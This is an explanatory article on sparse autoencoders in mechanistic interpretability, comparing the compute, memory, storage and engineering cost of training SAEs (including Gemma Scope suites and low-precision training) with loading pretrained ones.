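# Training sparse autoencoders versus loading pretrained ones: compute and engineering cost

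## What a sparse autoencoder is, and the two ways to get one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, use SAEs to see which concepts a model represents as it processes text, and to test what changes when they suppress or strengthen a concept. They can train an SAE themselves or download a pretrained one. Training takes computing time, storage and substantial engineering. Downloading avoids most of that, but whoever trained the SAE has already chosen the model, layer, size and training text.

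Whether you train an SAE or load a pretrained one, it works on a language model's activations. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its layers compute a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, for each token. An activation is one of these vectors, computed for one token at one place in the network, called the site or, in code, the hook point. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at three sites in each layer of Google's Gemma 2 models: the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of the MLP, a feed-forward network that works on each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

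### Why researchers decompose activations

Reading a model's activations one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from seeing it fire. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

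A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the concepts' directions must overlap, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours in two dimensions. Suppose the directions for red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart. When only red is present, projecting the vector onto the three directions gives 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others, and setting negative numbers to zero recovers the right answer exactly. When red and green are both present, the result is 0.5 for each, which identifies the right colours but at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel and every projection is zero. The arrangement works only if few concepts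 occur together, which is plausible for text because a sentence about case law is rarely also about Korean grammar or web servers.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks, but warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Later work has found meaningful features with a more complicated shape than a single direction. A dictionary of directions is therefore a working assumption about language models, though a fair amount of evidence supports it.

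Bricken's team tried to build models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a toy case in which the text contains four equally common features, each with its own correct next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token with certainty and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. The team therefore left the language model alone and decomposed its activations afterwards.

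### The equations

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x of n numbers into a much longer list of M numbers, nearly all zero, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the two weight matrices, W_enc and W_dec, and the two offset vectors, b_enc and b_dec. The activation function σ sets negative values to zero and, in versions such as TopK and JumpReLU, small positive ones too. Each of the M hidden units, called a latent, has a strength for the current token (its entry in f(x)) and a fixed direction (its column in W_dec). The reconstruction x̂ is b_dec plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's strength. Older papers call the latents "features", but Lieberum and colleagues usefully keep that word for the concepts in the language model, which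 a latent may or may not capture.

Recovering M numbers from a smaller number n is impossible in general. As Bricken and colleagues point out, it becomes possible only because almost all of the M numbers are zero, and the training loss has to enforce this:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. S measures how far f(x) is from sparse, and the coefficient λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Without the penalty, an SAE with 2n latents could copy every activation perfectly by giving each coordinate one latent for positive values and one for negative values, but the copy would be uninformative. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set S to the sum of the latents' strengths, known as the L1 penalty. They also held every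 latent's direction to a fixed length, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Lieberum's team penalised the number of active latents directly. TopK needs no penalty, since it keeps a fixed number of latents for each token.

This loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so somebody has to check after training whether the resulting latents correspond to concepts.

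### Size and quality: the standard measures

Width is the number of latents, M. The SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) have a width of 16,384 and take activations of 2,304 numbers as input, the size of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B. Each weight matrix has about 37.7 million entries, and the whole SAE has about 75.5 million parameters. That is small compared with a language model of over two billion parameters, but each SAE covers only one site in the model.

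L0 is the average number of latents active per token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer suite of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, with target L0 values from 10 to 150. Even at 150, fewer than 1% of the latents in a 16,384-wide SAE are active on a typical token.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. Papers often report its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's average squared error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. An SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained has an explained variance of 80%.

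That figure weights every part of an activation equally, but some parts may affect the language model's predictions more than others. So researchers also replace x with x̂, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its cross-entropy loss on next-token prediction rises. This increase is called the delta loss. The two measures can disagree. Lieberum and colleagues found that the unexplained variance was roughly comparable across their three sites, but the delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They suspect this is because later layers receive everything through the residual stream, whereas a single MLP or attention output is a small addition to it.

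Some papers rescale the delta loss into "loss recovered". *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* defines 100% as the model's normal loss and 0% as its loss with the MLP output set to zero. The score depends heavily on the loss after zeroing. If the normal loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.1, the loss recovered is 95% when zeroing raises the loss to 4.0, but 50% when zeroing raises it only to 2.2.

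### Training an SAE

To train a sparse autoencoder, the user first chooses a model, a site within it and a body of text. The tutorial in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide for the widely used open-source library SAELens, uses a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, the output of its MLP, and a collection of simple children's stories. The user also chooses the autoencoder's width, which is 16,384 in the tutorial, and a sparsity setting.

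The software then runs the language model on the text and records the activation at the chosen site for every token. The process uses no human labels and doesn't change the language model's weights. In the tutorial, the model processes 16 passages of 256 tokens at a time, which gives 4,096 activations per pass.

Activations from the same passage resemble one another, so the software collects them in an activation buffer, in memory or on disk, and shuffles them to give the SAE mixed batches. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in buckets of about a million activations. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not check this systematically. They also left out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Finally, they scaled the activations to a common size, because raw sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and a value of λ that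 suits one layer would otherwise fail at the next.

Optimisation is ordinary neural-network training. Each step reconstructs a batch of activations, computes the loss and adjusts the weights. The tutorial runs 30,000 steps with 4,096 activations per batch, or about 123 million tokens in total. The narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs used the same batch size but four billion tokens, which comes to nearly a million steps. Lieberum's team raised λ gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps.

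Next the researcher checks the result. During training, SAELens logs sparsity, reconstruction error, explained variance and the number of dead latents (those that never or almost never activate). Measuring the delta loss requires running the language model again with the reconstruction in place of the original activations. Lieberum's team used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens for their measurements.

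At this point the latents have numbers but no labels. Cunningham and colleagues automated the labelling. A language model reads passages on which a latent activates and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict the latent's activations on other passages, and the latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, one about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that its predictions correlated negatively with the actual activations. Even a good score is limited evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), discusses a comparison in which SAEs for language models with randomised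 weights reached aggregate scores similar to those for trained models in several settings, even though the randomised models had learned nothing.

### Loading an SAE

Loading a pretrained SAE skips all of these steps before labeling, and often labeling too. In the example from SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the user names a release, `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, and an SAE within it, `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. These names give most of the specification. The SAE was trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, in its pretrained rather than chat version, and has about 16,000 latents. One function call downloads the weights and returns a working SAE.

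The user still needs the language model. They load it, attach a hook (a short function that copies out the activations at a given point) to layer 12, and run their own text through. Calling `encode` on the copied activations gives 16,384 latent strengths per token, and `decode` gives the reconstruction. The next step in the guide is to compute the average L0 and the reconstruction error, which is a quick first test that the SAE and the activations match. They may not match even with the right model and layer. The guide warns that TransformerLens, a common library for inspecting language models, by default processes a model on loading in a way that changes its activations and may break the SAE. For many released SAEs, the user can look up what a latent responds to on Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source platform for browsing and steering the internals of models.

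### What "the cost of an SAE" can mean

Two published statements about the cost of training SAEs differ, but both can be right because the first refers to a single training run and the second to much larger projects. According to SAELens, a researcher can typically train a decent SAE for a real language model within hours on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Lieberum and colleagues write that SAEs can be highly expensive and difficult to train, and that this limits the ambition of interpretability research.

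A run is the training of one SAE at one site, with one width and one sparsity setting, in one pass through a budget of tokens. It mostly uses computing time and storage, and a researcher can estimate both fairly well in advance.

Getting an SAE good enough to use takes more compute and work, and it is hard to predict how much more. The total includes failed runs, runs used only to find good settings, evaluation, labelling and the researcher's time. Comparing options quickly increases the number of runs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* trained 90 SAEs to compare five architectures at six sparsity levels on each of three language models. It is also unclear when to stop. Bricken's team spent "quite some time" looking for a single metric to judge whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. Two years later, McDougall and colleagues still saw no consensus on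 a reliable measure of quality.

Whether an SAE is usable depends on its purpose. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four things an SAE might get right: recovering real structure, having latents with accurate descriptions, identifying computations the model actually uses, and helping with a practical task. Success at one does not imply success at another. For instance, on a benchmark of controlling which language a model answers in, an SAE-based method scored 42.3, while a simpler method that adds the difference between two average activations scored 84.5. The two methods edited different layers, which may explain part of the gap, but anyone who wanted an SAE for that task would need to know about the gap before calling the SAE usable.

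A suite is a collection of SAEs covering many layers, sites, widths or L0 values of a model. Studying a single layer doesn't require a suite, but tracing a computation from layer to layer requires an SAE at every step. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, which makes 204 sites at three per layer. Lieberum's team trained SAEs of two widths at every site, giving 408 combinations before any extras, and several sparsity levels for each combination, so the release contains over 2,000 SAEs. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk and used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports roughly 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters for the successor suite, which covers five sizes of Gemma 3 and includes several relatives of the SAE.

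## Compute and memory: from a one-dollar run to a full suite

Nearly all the time in a training run goes to running the language model on text to produce activations and training the SAE to reconstruct them. A researcher can estimate both steps before starting by counting arithmetic operations per token, which requires knowing only the size of the model, where in the model the activations are taken, and the width of the SAE.

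### Operations per token

When a network processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses these figures to estimate the training compute for its models. The estimate leaves out the attention operation, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

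An SAE with inputs of size d and width M has two weight matrices of d × M entries each, or 2dM parameters, so training takes about 6 × 2dM = 12dM operations per token. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for a dense SAE, which uses its full matrices on every token. The paper also lists the six large computations in a training step: the forward passes of the encoder and decoder, and the gradients for the encoder weights, the decoder weights, the latents and the bias subtracted from the input. Each takes 2dM operations per token, for a total of 12dM.

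For the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, d is 2,304. An SAE with 16,384 latents therefore needs 12 × 2,304 × 16,384 operations per token, or about 0.45 billion.

Computing the activation takes more compute than that. A full pass through Gemma 2 2B takes about 5.2 billion operations per token, according to *PULSE* (2026), a paper that uses pretrained SAEs to choose examples for prompts. But the model can stop at layer 12, which is the thirteenth of 26 because layers are numbered from zero. About 0.6 billion of the model's 2.6 billion parameters are in its vocabulary table, where it only looks up one row per input token. That leaves roughly one billion parameters that do arithmetic up to and including layer 12, or two billion operations per token.

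At 16,384 latents, the language model accounts for over 80% of the compute. The SAE's compute grows in proportion to its width and equals the language model's at about 73,000 latents. At 1,048,576 latents, the SAE needs 29 billion operations per token, about 14 times as many as the language model needs to produce the activation. Using each activation several times therefore saves the most compute when training narrow SAEs, while for very wide ones the savings have to come from the SAE's own computation.

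In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) took the second route at OpenAI. Their TopK SAEs keep only a few dozen latents per token, so most of the multiplications in a dense step involve zeros. They wrote GPU routines that skip the zeros in five of the six computations. Only the encoder's forward pass stays dense, because the SAE has to compute every latent before selecting the largest. Skipping the zeros cuts the arithmetic by up to a factor of six, which would bring the million-latent SAE down to about five billion operations per token. The routines require specialised programming, and they report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower at the largest scales.

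Wider SAEs also need more training tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number needed before an SAE stops improving grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 small and 0.65 on GPT-4. Doubling the width therefore doubles the compute per token and multiplies the number of tokens by about 1.5, so total compute roughly triples. They didn't have enough compute to follow this rule for their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, so they trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations and stopped before it had converged.

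### What single runs have cost

Adam Karvonen, a developer of the open-source training library dictionary_learning, has published one of the lowest estimates. He estimates that training six 16k-wide SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 200 million tokens would take about six hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and cost $1.20 in rental, or 20 cents per SAE.

The operation count supports him. If the site is layer 12 and all six SAEs train on the same activations, the language model needs about 4.0 × 10¹⁷ operations and the SAEs another 5.4 × 10¹⁷. Finishing in six hours would require 44 trillion operations per second, which is high but possible at about 60% of the card's nominal half-precision speed of 71 trillion. Running the language model separately for each SAE would triple the total.

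The price is low partly because the SAEs were trained on only 200 million tokens. Lieberum's team used four billion for even their narrowest SAEs, and training Karvonen's six on that many would cost about $24. A short run may be enough to compare two training methods, but an SAE that other people will rely on is usually trained on more text.

According to the SAELens documentation, a decent SAE takes hours to train on one A100, which holds for narrow SAEs. An A100 has a nominal speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that, training a 16k-wide SAE at layer 12 would take five and a half hours on a billion tokens and 22 hours on four billion. The documentation recommends at least two billion tokens for one version of JumpReLU, which would take at least 11 hours. Training a million-latent SAE on the same card would take about 46 days on 16 billion tokens, the number Lieberum's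 team used at that width.

Operation counts are less reliable for small language models, which often leave a GPU partly idle. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to another open-source library, describes training a 6,144-wide SAE on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using 800 million tokens. Training takes about six hours when the language model produces activations during the run, even though the whole job involves about an eighth as many operations as Karvonen's. It takes about 30 minutes when the activations are already on disk. Producing activations therefore takes about 90% of the six hours, compared with a little under two-thirds predicted from the operation count. It is safer to treat time estimates based on operation counts as minimums and to time a few hundred steps before committing to a long run.

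Google's figures can be used to check the formula more closely. Lieberum and colleagues report that a 131k-wide SAE took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's own accelerators, using 50.8% of their capacity. With the 3,584-number activations of Gemma 2 9B, the formula gives 23 trillion operations per batch, or 513 trillion per second. That is 52% of the eight chips' nominal 984 trillion operations per second, very close to the reported figure. Training on eight billion tokens takes 1.95 million batches and just over 24 hours on the eight chips, or about 195 chip-hours. This covers one SAE at one sparsity level and excludes the resources needed for its activations.

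A research project's compute use falls between these runs and a full suite. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports using 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours on H200s, a newer Nvidia data-centre GPU than the A100. Most of that time went on training transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, and on caching activations for one of the evaluations. The total excludes exploratory runs that produced no reported numbers.

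### How one run becomes a suite

Gemma Scope repeated a run like these across layers, sites, widths and sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues list the combinations they trained and the number of tokens used for each SAE, so the formula can be used to estimate the total compute. The table counts only the SAEs at one L0 value and uses the size of the residual stream for every site, which is slightly off for attention outputs.

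| Language model and SAE width | SAEs | Tokens per SAE | Operations, all SAEs (× 10²¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 78 | 4 billion | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 | 78 | 8 billion | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 | 126 | 4 billion | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 | 126 | 8 billion | 5.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 1,048,576 | 6 | 16 billion | 3.56 |
| Other widths, the 27B model and the chat model | 17 | 4 or 8 billion | 0.83 |
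| Total | 431 | | 11.7 |

Width affects compute far more than coverage does. The 204 narrowest SAEs cover every site in both models but account for about 4% of the arithmetic, while the six widest, at three layers of each model, account for 30%. Training only the first row (every site of Gemma 2 2B at 16,384 latents and one L0 value) would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, including those for the activations. That is about 360 hours on an A100 at 40% of its nominal speed.

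The release contains roughly 2,000 SAEs, or four or five L0 values per combination, which brings the estimate to about 5.4 × 10²² operations. The team's own figure is a little higher, at more than a fifth of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or more than about 6.3 × 10²². Tuning runs and a set of transcoders could plausibly account for the difference.

In their announcement of the release, Lieberum and colleagues put the total at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to run the larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. This agrees with the other total. Training nine billion parameters on eight trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²².

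Running the language model takes a tiny share of the suite's compute, because a single pass over the text yields activations for every site. Passing 16 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of the suite's total compute. Rerunning the model for each of the model's SAEs would have roughly doubled the compute for the whole project, so the team stored activations on disk.

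Smaller organisations have since trained suites too, but with narrower coverage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs at Alibaba. It covered three sites in every layer of Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, but only the residual stream of the first nine layers of the 8B model, and it still describes a comprehensive suite as highly resource-intensive. The 1.7B model had two widths and two L0 values at each of 84 sites, or 336 SAEs. If each SAE saw all nine billion tokens of the training set, the total is about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which would take the 14 GPUs around six weeks at 40% of nominal speed.

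Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 with more than a trillion parameters, covers a larger grid of configurations than its predecessor. At every layer of five Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues trained 12 SAEs, one for each combination of three sites, two widths and two L0 values. They added eight transcoders per layer and made a second version of all 20 networks for each model's chat variant, bringing the total to 40 per layer. They also covered more widths and L0 values at four layers of each model. The team saved some compute on the chat versions by fine-tuning the pretrained model's finished SAEs on conversations.

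Some of the networks in the release span several layers. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents, and a cross-layer transcoder does the same for the outputs of several MLPs. These are useful when a concept is spread over more than one layer, but McDougall and colleagues found that their parameters and naive operation counts both grow with the square of the number of layers. This is because a latent that belongs to one layer needs a separate output direction for that layer and for each later one it helps to reconstruct. Four layers make 10 pairings of latent layer and output layer, and 26 layers make 351.

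The team used a variant of Gao and colleagues' zero-skipping routines, which made the arithmetic grow roughly linearly. To fit the parameters in memory, they split the decoder weights across many devices. Multi-layer networks still took much more compute to train than single-layer ones, so the team shortened training by starting each one from latents of finished single-layer SAEs. Simply joining the SAEs produced many near-copies of the same concept from neighbouring layers, so they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they picked, excluded its closest match in every later layer.

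### Memory

An SAE that would train fast enough may still not fit in the GPU's memory. Training stores four numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient, and the running averages of the gradient and its square that Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps. In 32-bit precision each number takes four bytes, so the four take 16 bytes per parameter.

The 16k-wide SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 75.5 million parameters and needs 1.2 GB of memory to train, which fits on almost any modern GPU. Training one for each of the model's 78 sites at the same time would take about 94 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 holds. A single SAE with 1,048,576 latents has 4.8 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Gemma 2 2B itself, and needs 77 GB.

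These figures leave out the temporary results of each step, which can take up more memory than everything else. Before the SAE discards the small latents, it computes a strength for every latent on every token. A batch of 4,096 tokens and 262,144 latents gives a table of about a billion numbers, or 4 GiB, and a training step holds several such tables. At this width, the 16 bytes per parameter come to 18 GiB, but a run measured by the interpretability company Goodfire peaked at 49.57 GiB.

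One solution is to use more GPUs. Gao and colleagues split their 16-million-latent SAE 512 ways. Splitting an SAE is awkward because it has only two layers of weights, which rules out some of the usual techniques for dividing large models. The devices also have to exchange information about which latents are largest on each. The alternative is to store the numbers at lower precision.

### How far precision can drop

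*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by the Goodfire researcher chanind-goodfire, tests how far precision can be reduced in SAE training. It compares eleven recipes at one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. The recipes differ in the precision of the weights, the matrix multiplications and Adam's running averages (the optimiser state). The main comparison uses BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens.

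At 262,144 latents, storing the weights in 16 bits and the optimiser state in 8 bits cut peak memory from 49.57 to 22.46 GiB and made each step 1.41 times as fast.

To check whether quality suffered, the study used sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a property of a text from one, two or five latents. Over 113 tasks, 8-bit optimiser state lowered the average score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Full-precision runs that differed only in their random seed varied more, by 0.0056 and 0.0040. A separate test on Gemma, which edits latents to change the model's behaviour, also found no detectable loss. Only 4-bit state lowered the probing scores on both models by more than chance would explain.

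This is weaker evidence of equal quality than it may seem. Two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084 even though their SAEs were almost the same, so most of that variation comes from fitting the classifiers. As chanind-goodfire acknowledges, 8-bit state may still reduce quality by an amount too small for this benchmark to detect.

A second test did show a drawback. Language models produce much larger activations at the first token of a text than at other tokens, about 14 times the ordinary size in Gemma and 55 times in Qwen. The study left these first tokens out of training and measured how well each SAE reconstructed them. The table gives the results for Gemma, along with peak memory at 1,048,576 latents where the study reports it.

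| Recipe | Error on first tokens (full precision = 1) | Peak memory at 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit multiplications, one scale per matrix | 0.98 | |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit state | 0.99 | |
| Full precision | 1.00 | does not fit |
| 8-bit multiplications, one scale per row | 1.03 | |
| The same, with a high-precision gradient | 1.05 | |
| 16-bit weights, 16-bit state | 1.22 | 54.38 GiB |
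| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer state, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 45.54 GiB |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer state | 23.46 | 45.54 GiB |
| 16-bit weights, 4-bit integer state | 24.41 | 77.25 GiB |
| 8-bit multiplications by row, 8-bit integer state | 30.91 | 45.54 GiB |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit floating-point state | 65.68 | 45.51 GiB |

Lower precision in the weights and multiplications made almost no difference, though several of those results come from a single run. The damage appears once the optimiser state drops below 16 bits. It seems to depend more on the size of the input than on whether the SAEs had seen that kind of input before. On another kind of unseen token, with smaller activations than usual, all eleven recipes stayed between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error. On Qwen, however, 8-bit state raised the error on first tokens by a factor of 5.6, less than on Gemma,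 even though Qwen's first tokens have larger activations.

The 4-bit recipe needs more memory than the 8-bit ones because of a software flaw. At each update, the library expands both running averages to 32 bits all at once, when it could expand them one block at a time.

Stochastic rounding fixes most of this problem. Ordinary rounding picks the nearest value the format can store, so a small update may be lost every time. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with the odds set by distance. A number three-tenths of the way to the next storable value rounds up 30% of the time, so small updates are preserved on average. Stochastic rounding brought the error on every affected kind of token to within 2.2 times that of full precision, used no extra memory and added about 1.6% to the time per training step.

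Users can avoid the worst of the remaining error by leaving out the special token that opens a text when they apply the SAE, as many pipelines, including Gemma Scope's, do in training. Full-precision SAEs also reconstruct this first token badly, and wider ones do worse, with error rising from 2.8 times the ordinary level at 32,768 latents to 17 times at 131,072.

8-bit optimiser state caused a different problem in JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent. It rounded away most of the small updates that should have raised those thresholds. With the same data and sparsity setting, the average number of active latents per token (L0) was 17 at full precision, 70 with 8-bit state, and 86 with 8-bit state and stochastic rounding. This didn't show up in the training loss, so a researcher who didn't check L0 could easily compare SAEs of very different sparsity without noticing. In a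 shorter test with a single seed, keeping only the thresholds' optimiser state at full precision brought L0 back close to normal.

These results seem to conflict with the SAELens documentation, which warns that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, the 16-bit format used in the study. The SAELens developers don't understand why. The results may differ because chanind-goodfire kept a few sensitive calculations in 32 bits, including the biases and the sum of the reconstruction errors. Switching the whole SAE to 16 bits may give a worse result.

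At first, none of the eleven recipes saved enough memory to allow a wider SAE, because of the 32-bit quantities on that list. Whenever a calculation combined one of these small quantities with the huge table of latent strengths, the software converted the entire table to 32 bits. Converting the small quantities to 16 bits just before that point reduced peak memory from 42.72 to 22.46 GiB. The fix is simple, but someone had to notice that all the recipes were failing at the same width and work out why.

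### A million latents on one GPU

Fitting a million latents on one GPU required both lower precision and recomputation. The study recomputed the large temporary tables in blocks of 65,536 latents instead of storing them whole. At 524,288 latents, this cut memory from 44.63 to 22.93 GiB but made each step 1.39 times as long. With recomputation at full precision, the largest SAE that fit had 524,288 latents, so the 8-bit state doubled the maximum size.

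The study trained an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single 80 GB H100, with Gemma 2 2B producing activations on the same GPU. Memory use peaked at 56.5 GiB, and each step took 0.78 seconds. The run lasted only 200 steps, or about 820,000 tokens, which is less than one token per latent. It shows that an SAE this wide can train on one GPU, but not whether the SAE would be any good, because the study measured quality only up to 524,288 latents.

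Training time then becomes the obstacle. At that speed, 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. Lieberum's team trained their million-latent SAEs on 16 billion tokens, which would take the same GPU 35 days.

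## Storing activations, streaming them, or replaying a small buffer

Activations take up thousands of times as much space as the text that produces them. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token, so one activation takes 8,192 bytes in 16-bit precision, while the token itself takes only a few bytes. A billion tokens therefore take a few gigabytes as text but 8.2 TB as activations from a single site. The SAELens tutorial uses a one-layer model and 123 million tokens, but saving every activation in 32-bit precision would still take about 500 GB.

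Researchers supply activations for SAE training in three ways. Caching means generating all the activations once and keeping them on disk. Streaming means running the language model while the SAE trains and discarding each activation after use. Replay means storing a small set of activations and training on it many times.

### Caching every activation

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues cached all their activations in 32-bit precision. A residual stream activation from Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers and takes up 14,336 bytes, so eight billion of them, from one site in one layer, take up about 100 TiB. Every site in the 2B and 9B models took about 17 PiB. The rest of the 20 PiB total was used for the 27B model, a reserve of extra tokens, and the longer runs for the widest SAEs. McDougall and colleagues stored about five times as much for Gemma Scope 2, at 110 petabytes.

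The disks also have to be fast, because an SAE processes each batch quickly. The 131k-wide SAE for Gemma 2 9B takes 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations, so it reads about 1.3 GB per second, which is consistent with the team's statement that one SAE needs more than 1 GiB/s. SAEs that span several layers need more bandwidth, because the data in each batch grows with the number of layers.

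Training several SAEs on the same site would normally require each training job to read the stored activations separately. Lieberum's team avoided this with shared data servers. Each server read one continuous slice of the activations, held some batches in memory and replaced the oldest as it went. All the training jobs for that site took batches from these servers, so one read from disk could supply many SAEs. Because jobs ran at different speeds and some crashed, each job kept a list of the batches it had processed, and the servers could loop through the data again for any that fell behind. SAEs for the same site therefore weren't all trained on the same data in the same order, but the team considered the extra speed well worth this inconsistency.

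They also calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, though the exact figures would depend on the model and infrastructure. It probably doesn't hold for rented cloud storage. Amazon's standard service costs about $0.80 per terabyte per day, so storing the data for one site of Gemma 2 9B would cost about $90 a day. Regenerating it at layer 20, halfway through the model, would take about 150 hours on an A100 at 40% of its nominal speed, or $300 if the card rents for $2 an hour. At those prices, storage costs more than regeneration after three or four days.

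Cloud storage can still work well for small models. An open-source experiment with GPT-2 small stored activations for 678 million tokens on Amazon's servers and trained a 24,576-wide SAE on 300 million of them in 26 minutes, not counting the time to generate them. This required downloading about 550 MB per second using many parallel requests, since the standard download tools managed only about 250. The SAE was a Switch SAE, which divides its latents into groups and uses only one group per token. An ordinary TopK SAE of the same width could process only about 50 MB per second on the same GPU, so a faster download would not have sped up its training.

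For very large models, generating the cache takes substantial engineering work. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting three billion activations, about 33 TB after compression, from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models efficiently, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could finish in six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, while a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

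SGLang gets its speed partly by joining unrelated texts into one batch and splitting long texts into pieces, so Goodfire had to record which text and position each activation came from and put the pieces back in order. Writing to disk could also have delayed the model, so the software copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, and separate processes then move it to main memory and to disk. Caching makes particular sense for a model this size because the model occupies eight GPUs whenever it runs, and streaming would keep them occupied for as long as the SAE took to train.

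A cache is useful only with an exact record of the model, site and text that produced it. OSU NLP Group's *saev Sharded Activation File Protocol* labels each cache with a code computed from its settings, so two caches get the same label only if their settings match. With SAELens, the user has to keep track of these settings. Its caching tool, `CacheActivationsRunner`, runs the language model over a dataset and writes the activations to disk. To train on them, the user sets `use_cached_activations=True`, gives the location of the files, and makes sure that all the options the two steps share are identical. The tool can also upload the cache for other people to use. The documentation recommends caching for experiments with training settings, but warns that it can need more disk space than is available.

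### Streaming through a shuffled buffer

Streaming needs almost no storage, but the activations still need shuffling, which SAELens does with a buffer in memory. SAELens fills the buffer, shuffles it, uses half of the activations as training batches, refills the empty half from the language model and shuffles again. After a refill, half of the buffer is new, about a quarter comes from the previous refill, an eighth from the one before that, and so on.

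The tutorial's buffer holds 64 batches of 16 passages, each 256 tokens long, or 262,144 activations. At 4 KiB each, they take up 1 GiB. Each refill adds 512 passages, so a training batch of 4,096 activations contains about four from each of the newest passages. Without the buffer, it would contain 256 activations from each of only 16 passages.

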